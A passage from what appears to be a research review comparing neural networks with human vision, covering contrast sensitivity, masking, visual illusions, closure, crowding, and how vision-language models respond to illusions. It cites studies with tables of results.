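| PSNR-Y | Squared differences in pixel brightness | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | Local comparison of structure | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MS-SSIM | SSIM at several scales | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS | AlexNet features | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| LPIPS | VGG features | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| DISTS | Features of a deep convolutional network | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
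| TOPIQ | Transformer | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | Model of human vision | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| ColorVideoVDP | Model of human vision | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

LPIPS and DISTS predicted masking well without being trained on masking data. They also showed the dip in threshold at faint masks, but at higher contrasts than people do. The transformer-based TOPIQ and AHIQ showed masking only at clearly visible contrasts. Near threshold, their predicted quality fell anomalously. SSIM showed almost no masking.

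SSIM's sensitivity also keeps rising with spatial frequency, so it gives too much weight to fine distortions and too little to the medium-frequency ones that people notice most. MS-SSIM, which repeats the calculation on smaller and smaller copies of the image, is most sensitive to medium frequencies. ColorVideoVDP had the best detection score, but this was largely guaranteed because it contains castleCSF, the formula used to compute the human curve.

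No metric reproduced contrast constancy. Many of them weight each frequency by a fixed sensitivity S(f), so a grating of contrast c lies at a distance S(f)·c from plain grey. A test grating then matches a reference grating when

c(test) = c(reference) × S(reference) / S(test)

If contrasts were matched by the ratio of sensitivities, a fine grating with a sensitivity of 50 would always need five times the contrast of a reference with a sensitivity of 250. A reference contrast of 0.01 would require 0.05, but one of 0.4 would require 2, which is impossible because contrast cannot exceed 1. People would accept a fine grating with a contrast of about 0.4 as a match for the 0.4 reference.

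A rule that subtracts each pattern's threshold from its contrast before matching comes closer to human behaviour. The threshold is 1/250 = 0.004 for the reference and 1/50 = 0.02 for the test pattern. A faint reference of 0.01 is 0.006 above its threshold, so the matching test contrast is 0.02 + 0.006 = 0.026, more than twice the reference. A strong reference of 0.4 is matched at 0.416, almost the same contrast.

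Metrics without any spatial processing, such as PSNR-Y, show constancy at high contrast but also at low contrast, where people need more contrast to match coarse and fine gratings. PSNR-Y and ColorVideoVDP have the same error of 0.33, but for opposite reasons. MS-SSIM had the smallest error, yet its matches did not flatten at high contrast either. This failure is not visible from the score alone, so Hammou and colleagues also plot the matches.

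In the other tests, LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ generally gave too much weight to colour contrast. Only FovVideoVDP and ColorVideoVDP predicted human sensitivity to flicker, partly because most video metrics compare too few frames at a time to distinguish flicker rates.

### Shallow networks that clean up the retinal image

Much smaller networks can develop a contrast sensitivity curve of roughly human shape when trained on a suitable task. In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders, networks that output a picture rather than a label. The networks had to recover clean photographs from versions blurred by a model of the eye's optics, with noise like that of the colour receptors. The idea goes back to Atick and colleagues, who argued three decades earlier that human contrast sensitivity may result from making the retinal image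 clearer.

An autoencoder outputs a picture, so the researchers did not need to measure distances between features. They fed in a grating and divided the contrast of the output grating by that of the input. In the table, the reconstruction error is the difference between the network's output and the clean photograph, and the curve error is the difference between the network's sensitivity and human sensitivity to light-dark, red-green and yellow-blue gratings. The results are for networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive input unchanged and block negative input.

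| Network | Reconstruction error | Error of the sensitivity curves |
|---|---|---|
| No network (degraded image) | 15.5 | – |
| Best linear filter | 13.1 | 24.4 |
| 2 layers | 10.8 | 24.5 |
| 4 layers | 9.1 | 28.5 |
| 6 layers | 8.5 | 33.1 |
| 8 layers | 8.7 | 31.6 |

Deeper networks restored the photographs better, but their sensitivity curves were less like those of humans. The average gap from the human curves was 11% of peak human sensitivity for the best network and 15% for the worst. Most of the difference came from colour, as the deeper networks weakened red-green patterns too much. The researchers think that fine colour patterns contribute so little to the reconstruction error that a flexible network need not preserve them. When they retrained one six-layer network 20 times from new random starts, it flattened the red-green curve every time.

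The linear filter had the smallest curve error, but its gain cannot change with contrast. In two-layer networks, the response levelled off as contrast increased, as it does in people. In deeper networks, the response often rose linearly or even more steeply at high contrast. Deeper networks also had larger curve errors when trained on film of moving scenes.

The training task mattered more than the training images. Two-layer networks trained only to correct the colour of the lighting had errors of 35 to 43, and four-layer networks trained only to copy clean photographs had errors of 29 to 42. Networks trained to remove blur and noise from Pink Panther cartoons had curves about as human-like as those of networks trained on photographs.

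Li and colleagues made some choices that favour the networks. They stretched each network's curves along both axes to best fit the human ones, so the errors measure shape but not absolute sensitivity or the exact position of the peak. They also used contrasts of at least 0.07, well above the lowest human thresholds, because residual noise in the output would have hidden weaker gratings. Even the best networks lost too little sensitivity at low frequencies, and they were more sensitive to yellow-blue than to red-green, whereas humans are more sensitive to red-green.

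### Trained classifiers and yes/no questions

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, reached a much more positive conclusion about large networks than Cai and colleagues did. They tested 240 networks trained on various tasks. They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of a network's features, to compare the contrast of natural images, and then tested it on detecting gratings.

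Every architecture produced human-like sensitivity curves. The curve for light-dark patterns was an upside-down U, and sensitivity to colour patterns was greater when they were coarse than when they were fine. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise, matched people best, but those trained on edge detection or object recognition also produced human-like curves.

Whether a network detects a faint grating can depend on whether its features are compared by angle or read by a trained classifier. Suppose a network has two features, with values 100 and 1 for plain grey and 100 and 2 for a faint grating. The angle between the two lists is about 0.01 radians, so S is only 0.003 and the grating is nearly invisible by this measure. But a classifier can learn to ignore the first feature and use the second, which doubles.

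The classifier never learned from human thresholds, so it did not simply copy the human curve. Cai and colleagues' objection that learning to compare contrast adds a bias still applies.

Researchers can avoid choosing a read-out for the features by asking the model a question. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) did this with eight open models that accept pictures and text. They showed the models noise of different frequencies at 160 contrast levels and asked, in 25 wordings, whether the image contained a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time.

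The correlation between the models' average curves and the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Qwen2.5VL-3B's curve was closest to the human one in shape, and LLaVA-1.5 was closest to human levels of sensitivity, but no model matched people on both. Rewording the question changed some models' answers a great deal, especially those of the InternVL2.5 models, while LLaVA's answers were more stable.

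Yes/no questions allow a bias that forced choice removes, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will seem more sensitive than it is. The formula Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted doesn't correct for this, because it assumes a model never reports a pattern at zero contrast.

The curves did predict some behaviour, though. The researchers removed one band of frequencies from photographs, or added noise in one band, while keeping the total change in pixels constant. Two InternVL3 models named objects least accurately when the change was in the band to which they were most sensitive.

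### How the read-out can create or hide an effect

An effect may appear in one layer of a network and not in another. In their 240 networks, Akbarinia and colleagues found the human-like curve at early layers in some architectures and at intermediate or final layers in others. Testing only the last layer would have missed the curve in some of these architectures.

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* shows that sensitivity to different wavelengths in BioMultiLayer's first layer closely follows the human curves, because the designers built these in. By the last layer, this sensitivity has changed so much that the network fails the test of wavelength sensitivity. Crispening, the human tendency to see brightness differences best when patches are close in luminance to their background, appears in the last layer but not the first.

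Choosing the best layer for each effect is defensible, because different stages of human vision also have different functions. But a researcher who searches many layers and reports the best one may find a match by chance. Brain-Score, which ranks networks by their similarity to the brain, reduces this risk by using separate data to match layers to brain areas.

A read-out can also produce an effect that the network doesn't have. Ordinary picture files store approximately the luminance raised to the power 1/2.2, so adding a faint grating of contrast c to a uniform field with stored value v changes the pixels by up to about v·c/2.2. The distance between the images with and without the grating is therefore proportional to v·c. When luminance falls from 100 to 10, v falls by a factor of 2.8, and so does sensitivity measured by distance. The angle between the two lists of pixels depends only on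 the change relative to v, so sensitivity measured by angle stays constant, as Weber's law requires. Raw pixels, with no network processing, therefore obey Weber's law when compared by angle but not when compared by distance.

Control experiments can detect effects produced by the read-out rather than by training. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks* reports Weber's law in five networks trained to recognise objects but not in a VGG-16 with random weights, and the study's findings held under several distance measures. Training must therefore have produced the effect.

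The way pictures store brightness may also explain why every encoder Cai and colleagues tested lost sensitivity too quickly in dim light. They point out that training photographs are presumably well exposed and contain little information in their darkest parts.

The assumed viewing distance also affects how closely a network appears to match human vision. A grating with a period of 4 pixels has 15 cycles per degree at 60 pixels per degree but 3.75 at 15 pixels per degree. A network that is most sensitive to this grating would therefore look almost exactly human at 15 pixels per degree but far from human at 60. Cai and colleagues call their value of 60 arbitrary, and Li and colleagues allowed the frequency scale to vary by a factor of 0.75 to 4.5.

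The same metric can score very differently in different test set-ups. ColorVideoVDP scored 0.55 for detecting light-dark Gabor patches in the study of encoders and 0.89 for detection in the study of metrics, although both studies used castleCSF as the human reference. The study of metrics used much larger images and a darker simulated display, and may also have calculated its scores slightly differently.

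### Does a trained read-out belong to the model?

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* argues that information in a layer is weak evidence of human-like vision if only a complicated classifier can extract it. The retina contains all the information that vision uses, yet nobody would accept it as a model of the rest of the visual system. If a network looks human only when paired with a powerful classifier, the classifier may be responsible for the resemblance. The researchers therefore prefer the simplest possible read-out, the distance between responses.

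Using a plain distance between features also involves assumptions, however, because it gives every feature equal weight and has no internal noise. The brain must also turn the activity of its early visual areas into a decision. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) makes this step, the read-out, an explicit part of the model. It projects the fixed features of CORnet-S, a network whose four blocks correspond to successive areas of the visual cortex, onto a small number of dimensions.

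The model represents each image as a cloud of possible internal responses in this space. To judge which of two distorted images is closer to an original, it draws one random sample from each of the three clouds and picks the distorted image whose sample is nearer to the original's. Training on human choices sets the projection, the size and shape of the clouds, and the distance formula.

On BAPPS, a set of human choices between distorted images, this model agreed with people on 68.8% of judgements. Plain distances between unmodified features agreed on 64.0% for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and 65.3% for OpenCLIP. SSIM, a simple formula, reached 64.1%, so DINOv3's features did no better than SSIM when compared this way. The highest score any model could reach was 79.7%.

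The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the read-out, because Zhao and colleagues also changed the network. They fitted the model to choices between photographs, not to thresholds, so its masking and detection remain unknown. About ten dimensions were generally enough for low-level distortions. A read-out this small is easier to inspect than a large classifier, and it can be tested on patterns it was not fitted to.

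### A standard set of tests

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* proposes its ten tests as a standard set to make such comparisons less arbitrary. Researchers can feed the calibrated images to any network that takes images as input and plot its responses.

About 70% of the tests have known human curves, and the score for these is the correlation between the network's curve and the human one. The researchers compute a single correlation over groups of curves so that a network cannot score well if, for example, its responses to colour are far too strong relative to its responses to light and dark. Most of the masking tests have no comparable human measurements, but the order of the curves is known, with weaker responses expected when the mask is stronger or closer to the target in orientation. The researchers use a rank correlation to measure how well a network preserves this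 order.

The researchers recommend looking at the plots as well as the scores. For example, PerceptNet's response curves for red-green patches on different backgrounds were in the right order, which gave a good rank correlation, but they were almost straight, while human curves are S-shaped.

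## Which illusions and grouping effects do networks show, and what does it depend on?

A grey square looks darker on white paper than on black paper, although a light meter gives the same reading in both cases. Illusions like this make good tests because people err in a known direction, and a system that simply passed on the pixel values would make no error. Grouping effects test how vision joins separate parts into one figure. For example, people see a triangle when only its corners are shown.

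A target's surroundings can change how it looks. In simultaneous contrast, the target looks less like its surroundings, as the grey square does. ("Contrast" has a different meaning here than it does for a grating.) In assimilation, the target looks more like its surroundings, so thin grey lines can look lighter among white stripes than among black ones.

### Networks that clean up pictures

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained three very small networks on photographs, one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct the colour of the lighting. Each had a single hidden layer with eight filters. The networks output pictures, so the researchers could feed in an illusion and measure the brightness of the targets in the result. Four of the five illusions contain identical grey targets in different surroundings.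 The fifth, the Chevreul illusion, is a staircase of uniform grey bands, and people see each band as lighter at one edge and darker at the other.

| Illusion (grey version) | Noise removal | Colour correction | Blur removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon (squares in a grid) | as in people | reversed | reversed |
| Hong-Shevell (rings) | as in people | as in people | as in people |
| White (bars on stripes) | as in people, weaker | as in people | as in people |
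| Luminance gradient (circles on a shaded field) | as in people, weaker | as in people | as in people |
| Chevreul | absent | absent | as in people |

Cleaning up a picture can cause illusions because each output pixel depends on its neighbours. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a network can remove noise by averaging them. Suppose it gives a grey target of 0.5 a weight of 0.8 and the surround a weight of 0.2. On a surround of 0.9 the output is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and on a surround of 0.1 it is 0.42. Each target shifts towards its surround, which is assimilation. Removing blur requires exaggerating differences instead. With weights of 1.2 and −0.2, the same surrounds give 0.42 and 0.58, which is simultaneous contrast. People see assimilation in the Dungeon illusion, but the blur-removing network produced contrast. The real networks combine eight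 filters with a nonlinear step, so this weighted sum is only a rough guide.

These illusions were fragile. In people, they generally get stronger as the pattern gets finer. The noise-removing network followed this trend when the targets grew from 4 pixels to 8, losing the grey Dungeon effect, but it also nearly lost the effect when the targets shrank. Gomez-Villa and colleagues then built a denoiser with four hidden layers and altered it in ways that are common in larger networks. Pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, reversed the grey Dungeon effect. Filters that skip pixels removed the luminance gradient illusion. Shortcuts that carry one layer's output past later layers cancelled both effects in grey pictures in nearly every version.

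In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained networks with two or four hidden layers to remove noise, blur or both. Across these three goals and five grey illusions, the smaller networks' output shifted in the same direction as human perception in 14 of 15 cases, and the larger networks' in 12. A 17-layer denoiser built for practical use got only two of the five illusions right, and its shifts were tiny, perhaps because a clean drawing has nothing for a good denoiser to remove.

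The direction of a shift is a poor guide to its size, and an output brightness of 0.58 has no obvious human equivalent, so the follow-up copied a colour-matching experiment. A person looks at a coloured patch in a coloured surround and adjusts another patch, on a neutral background, until the two look the same. For a network, the researchers search for the patch on a neutral background that gives the same internal response as the patch in the coloured surround. Both methods produce a colour, so the results can be compared directly. The networks' matches differed from the human ones, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues advise caution in using such networks to study human vision.

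### Training goal or architecture?

If cleaning up pictures causes illusions, large image generators should have them too, since many learn by removing noise. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, compared six such models with three classifiers, which learn to put images into categories. Five of the denoisers shared a convolutional design, and the sixth was a transformer. The researchers used 35 colour illusions, each with two regions of the same colour that look different to people. They measured how differently each layer responded to the two regions, then divided the average difference by its spread across pictures.

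All six denoisers reached at least 0.5 on this scale, and the classifiers reached 0.5 or less. In the most closely studied model, which generates pictures of churches, the signal peaked at 0.66 in the narrow middle of the network. The difference between the regions was two to four times as large as in matching pictures without the illusion's surroundings.

The signal seems to affect processing inside the network but not its output. Switching off the 140 channels most sensitive to illusions cut the signal in a neighbouring layer by 44%, compared with about 5% for random sets of channels. But when Ranka and Chopra copied the responses to an illusion into the processing of a plain picture, the generated pixels didn't measurably change. They call such signals "perceptual phantoms". Earlier researchers had judged most denoisers by their output, and these models would appear to have no illusions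 if judged that way.

Ranka and Chopra conclude that training a network to remove noise matters more than its architecture. The effect appeared in two quite different architectures. However, they compared existing models instead of training one architecture for both denoising and classification, so the classifiers may differ from the denoisers in other ways. Each model's score is also the highest of many (246 for the church model), and the scores correlate poorly with human brightness perception outside simple grey patterns. Across the 35 colour illusions, the correlation with an established model of human brightness perception was close to zero, although that model was not designed for colour.

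The small networks of 2018 give cleaner evidence that the Dungeon effect depends on both the training goal and the architecture. Changing the goal from removing noise to removing blur reversed the effect in the same architecture, and adding shortcuts without changing the goal eliminated it.

### Illusory motion in networks that predict video

In the rotating snakes illusion, rings of coloured segments in a still image appear to turn slowly. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues tested this illusion on PredNet, a network that learns to predict what comes next in a video (*Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, 2018). PredNet predicted that the rings would rotate, a human-like error, even though its training goal had nothing to do with illusions.

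Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that PredNet's predictions only partly match what people see. PredNet predicted rotation in four rings at once, but people don't see rotation in the ring they are attending to, and the speed they see varies from moment to moment. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that the mechanisms must differ, because the human illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, which PredNet doesn't have.

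The Rotating Snakes illusion may also arise without learned prediction. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced it with an array of standard motion detectors whose outputs level off before being summed. The model has no adjustable parameters, and it also predicts the weak reverse motion that people see at certain grey levels. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, from the same group as the PredNet study, extended the test to 1,500 still images. Their predictive networks clearly separated illusory images from the rest. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck with a single picture, but it doesn't show that human vision produces the illusion by prediction.

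### Networks that recognise objects

A network that names objects has no output picture to inspect. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, therefore restated perceptual effects as comparisons of distance. In the Thatcher effect, a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright and almost normal when it is inverted. So the distance between the normal and altered face should be larger in the upright position:

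index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

Jacob and colleagues tested 13 effects in an untrained VGG-16 and in five networks trained on ImageNet photographs, judging each network by its last layer. A positive index means the network shows the effect.

| Effect | Untrained network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirror images look more alike than upside-down ones | no | all five |
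| Objects are harder to name in an unlikely scene | no | all five |
| The response to several objects is the average of the separate responses | no | all five |
| Weber's law for line length | no | all five |
| Units selective for shape are also selective for texture | yes | all five |
| Sensitivity to the relative size of parts | yes | all five |
| Thatcher effect | no | one of five |
| Large shapes stand out more than the small shapes that form them | yes | none |
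| Surface shape, 3D shape, occlusion, order in depth, natural parts | no | none |

Architecture alone can thus produce some effects. Training added four more to every network but removed one, the preference for large shapes. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this preference disappeared because ImageNet includes about 90 kinds of dog, which a network can tell apart only by small details. They did not test this by training on less similar categories.

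The Thatcher effect depends strongly on training. A VGG-16 trained to recognise faces showed it clearly, while the same architecture trained on objects showed it only in some intermediate layers. Image and video generators show it as well. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) measured the error of 25 such generators when predicting normal and altered faces from noisy versions. Altering an upright face raised the error far more than altering an inverted one. Across 280 pairs of pictures, the rise in error correlated with people's ratings of unnaturalness at up to 0.84.

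Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, offer a toolbox for tests of this kind. It contains images for 30 psychological findings, with settings that let researchers vary size, colour and background. There are three ways to test a network:

- comparing its responses to pairs of images
- asking it to name objects in unusual styles, such as dotted outlines
- training a small decoder on its features, for instance to estimate the size of a circle, and then applying the decoder to an illusion

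Researchers ran nine perception experiments from a larger set on 15 networks, most of which score highly on the Brain-Score benchmark. The networks consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing ones. Results varied for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. Most networks did show the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, but some of their estimates were ten times the true size. No network came close to people at naming objects in altered drawings, where human accuracy is above 90%.

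The toolbox results on occlusion seem to contradict those of Jacob and colleagues. When one shape partly covers another, people treat the covered shape as complete. Biscione and colleagues found evidence of this in their networks, but Jacob and colleagues found none in theirs. The two studies used different networks and also scored them differently. Biscione and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect, which makes a match with human perception more likely, and they note that some of the matches do not hold up under closer analysis.

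### Closure

Closure is the tendency to see a whole figure in separate fragments. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out of them make a white triangle appear, with edges that are not in the picture. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, asked whether a network could acquire closure from photographs alone. They used outlines of triangles with the middle of each side missing. In some images the three corners lined up, and in others each corner was turned so that they no longer formed a triangle. The measure is

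closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

where similarity compares the network's responses to two images. If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.9 to the complete triangle and the disordered ones 0.7, closure is 0.2.

In Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, closure increased steadily as more of each side became visible, as it does in people. Kim and colleagues then varied one factor at a time.

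| Network | Closure |
|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | rises with visible edge length |
| Trained on white noise | zero |
| Trained on photographs with the pixels rearranged | none |
| Trained on photographs with random labels | weak |
| Untrained | weak |

The rearranged photographs contain the same information as the originals, but neighbouring pixels have been separated. Inception's filters each cover a small patch, so they can pick up edges and corners only if neighbouring pixels stay together. Closure in this network therefore needed both natural images and local filters. The weak closure in the untrained network must come from the architecture, because the weights were random. Closure was stronger when the network was trained with correct labels, but it didn't depend on them entirely.

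Aligned corners also lie on the outline of the complete triangle, so even a pixel-by-pixel comparison might rate them as more similar to it. The network trained on noise scored zero with the same images, so overlap alone is unlikely to be the cause. Still, the measure does not show that the network fills in the missing edges.

In 2018, Baker and colleagues looked for filled-in edges in AlexNet and found none. They trained the network to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, added random noise to the images, and worked out which pixels affected its answers. Noise along the illusory edges affects people's answers but did not affect the network's. Kim and colleagues reply that this method shows which parts of the image matter, not how the network responds internally, and that people too may complete figures at a late stage of vision.

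The result depends on the network as well as the method. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Closure*, repeated the triangle test with nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using larger images so that all the turned corners would fit. Closure rose with edge length in VGG16, EfficientNet, Inception, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, but stayed around zero in AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet. Across all their experiments, which included Kanizsa figures, only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed closure consistently. Training on natural photographs therefore doesn't guarantee closure in a convolutional network, and a result from Inception or AlexNet can't be assumed to hold for the others.

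### Crowding and uncrowding

Crowding occurs when nearby objects make it hard to identify a target that would be easy to identify alone. According to Bouma's law, only neighbours within a certain distance of the target have this effect. That distance is often put at half the target's distance from the centre of gaze, so for a letter 8 degrees from the centre of gaze it is 4 degrees.

Researchers can measure crowding with a vernier, two vertical lines with a small sideways offset. Observers say whether the offset goes left or right, and they do much worse when a square surrounds the vernier. Performance recovers when more squares are added on both sides, even if these lie outside Bouma's window. This recovery is called uncrowding. It depends on the whole arrangement, since replacing some of the squares with stars brings crowding back. The usual explanation is that identical squares form a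 group, which vision can separate from the vernier.

Crowding is easy to explain in a feedforward network, where signals pass only from earlier to later layers. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Bouma's window*, reason that each layer pools the target with its neighbours, so more neighbours add more clutter. No connections lead back from the layers that recognise groups to those that process the vernier. Such a network should therefore show crowding but not uncrowding.

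In *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020) tested small networks for uncrowding. They trained the networks on verniers and on groups of identical shapes, but never on both in one image, and then tested them with the vernier inside the shapes. The score was the percentage of correct answers with five shapes minus the percentage with one, so a positive score means uncrowding. Capsule networks, which repeatedly sort features into objects, showed uncrowding. Feedforward networks did not, and neither did versions with connections within a layer or back to an earlier one.

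In a separate experiment, people saw a vernier between two lines or two boxes for 20 to 640 milliseconds. Crowding from the boxes eased when the display lasted longer than about 100 milliseconds, but crowding from the lines persisted at every duration. Doerig and colleagues take this as a sign that human vision needs time to separate the boxes from the vernier.

Human vision is slow here, but that doesn't prove that a feedforward network must fail. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) further trained VGG19, a feedforward network pretrained on ImageNet, on verniers and shapes shown side by side without overlapping. When they trained only the final read-out, accuracy fell to chance once a shape surrounded the vernier, and adding more shapes didn't help. When they trained the whole network, accuracy dropped with one shape and climbed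 steadily as they added more.

The experiment shows that a feedforward network can uncrowd, but not that it usually will. One of the eight training runs failed, and only about two of the other seven clearly showed uncrowding. AlexNet could not do the task even when trained directly on crowded verniers, possibly because its coarse first filters blur the offset.

The same study tested another kind of grouping. Each image held 256 Gabor patches, and in half of the images 12 of them lined up along a smooth path. Doshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's features to detect whether a path was present, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

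| Network | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, untrained | below 60% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 68% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | about 69% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | 58% |
| AlexNet, then trained on paths | 94% |

Training on paths that bend by about 20 degrees from one patch to the next also gave the network a human-like pattern of errors on straighter and more curved paths. So AlexNet's architecture allows the effect, but learning to classify photographs does little to encourage it.

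### Are some of the failures unfair?

Funke and colleagues argue that many comparisons between people and machines are poorly matched. People have a lifetime of visual experience, while a network may have only its training set. They advise researchers to isolate the mechanism they are studying, match the conditions for people and machines, separate necessary mechanisms from sufficient ones, test whether results generalise, and avoid assuming that a machine uses human strategies.

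Funke and colleagues revisited a set of 23 visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of drawings. Earlier researchers had found that feedforward networks could learn rules about position but did badly when the rule was whether two shapes were the same or different. Some concluded that such reasoning needs feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on 28,000 examples of each puzzle, and reached high accuracy on all 23. The earlier failure had therefore come from how the networks were trained rather than a limit of feedforward processing. People need only a few examples, though, so they still learn faster. The uncrowding experiments followed a similar course.

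Success can be just as misleading, because a network may not solve a task the way people do. In another of their cases, the task was to say whether an image contained a closed outline among stray lines. A ResNet-50 was right on 99.95% of the images and people on 88%, but the network fell to about chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. Tracing the whole outline was not necessary, since a second network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels still reached nearly 90%. It could do this because a loose end on a short line usually meant that the outline was open. The ResNet-50 did well on some images where this shortcut fails, so it must have relied on something else.

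The objection is weaker against tests that need no training, such as the distance comparisons of Jacob and colleagues, who argue that networks should respond sensibly to odd drawings the first time they see them because people do. Extra training is fair in a test of what a network can learn, but not in a test of whether it already resembles human vision.

### Seeing an illusion or recalling it

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are harder to test for illusions than smaller networks because their training data include famous illusions and explanations of them. A model may recognise the Müller-Lyer figure and answer that the top line looks longer based on what it has learned people say about the figure.

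In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) used fake illusions to test whether models distinguish actual from apparent size. In a genuine Ebbinghaus figure, two equal circles look unequal, but in the fake version the circle that looks larger really is larger. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT which circle was bigger and, separately, which one appeared bigger.

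Without a worked example, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions and Claude 3.5 for 61%, about the same as 52 human participants at 62.5%. GPT-4o then answered both questions correctly for only 3 of the fake versions of the 21 images it had got right, and Claude 3.5 for none of 17. The typical human answer was right for every fake. Both models usually answered that the unequal circles were equal, evidently because they recognised the figure and repeated the well-known fact about it.

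Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking off and on. He drew 25 illusions in three versions. The normal version favours one answer, the reversed version swaps the misleading elements, and the control leaves them out. He asked about each image at eight levels of instruction, from a false fact, through a neutral question, a warning and the name of the illusion, to the true answer. At one level he asked which line *is* longer, and at the others which line *looks* longer.

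The models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time when asked what was physically true, and Sonnet did so less than 1% of the time. When asked how the picture looked, they mostly gave the illusory answer, and they still did so 71% to 89% of the time after being told the truth. People also continue to see illusions after learning the truth.

A model could get a high percentage by habitually answering "top". For questions with two sides, Watanabe therefore computed the share of answers naming the illusory side among those that named a side. A model that always said "top" would score 0.5, because the reversed version moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.85 after being told the truth, and Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, little better than chance. By this measure and a similar one for yes/no questions, Sonnet with thinking showed an effect driven by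 the picture in 16 of the 25 illusions.

Sonnet named the illusory side every time for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures but showed no reliable effect for the Jastrow figure. In the toolbox experiments, by contrast, Biscione and colleagues found that most networks showed the Jastrow illusion and none consistently showed the Müller-Lyer. Using a decoder to estimate length may not measure the same thing as asking a model questions.

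The models still relied partly on recall. For the Kanizsa triangle, they reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of the controls, where the shapes face outwards and people see none. The same happened with the Fraser spiral and two motion illusions. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its usual answer before replying.

Reversing the figure rules out a fixed preference for one side, but not a memorised rule. A model could notice which circle has small circles around it and recall that such circles look larger, which gives the right answer for both versions. Watanabe accepts that his data can't separate this from human-like perception. He also didn't repeat the test that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had failed. He did show that the models could detect a real difference of 10%, with accuracy between 77% and 100%, but only in controls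 without the misleading elements. Adding real differences of various sizes to the illusions would show how large a difference cancels each one, and the same measurement on people would provide a comparison.

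## How do the training images or sounds change what a network perceives?

Most of the networks compared so far differ in several ways at once, so a failure could come from the training data, the training goal or the architecture. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers can train copies of one architecture on different images or sounds and give every copy the same test. Kim and colleagues did this for closure, which disappeared when they trained Inception on white noise. Researchers have since run similar experiments on the tilt of lines, the pitch and location of sounds, and the choice between shape and texture.

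### Rotated photographs

People notice a small tilt more easily in a nearly vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one. This difference, called the oblique effect, also occurs in cats, octopuses and goldfish. Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones, so vision may devote most of its limited resources to the most common orientations, an idea called efficient coding. The effect could also come from anatomy, because parts of the retina and of the systems for balance and eye movement are organised around the horizontal axis. Researchers can't easily separate the two explanations by studying people, because everyone grows up seeing many vertical and horizontal edges.

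Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, made three versions of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs: upright, rotated by 22.5 degrees and rotated by 45 degrees. They faded each photograph to grey outside a circle to remove its straight borders. They then trained twelve VGG-16 networks to name objects, four on each version.

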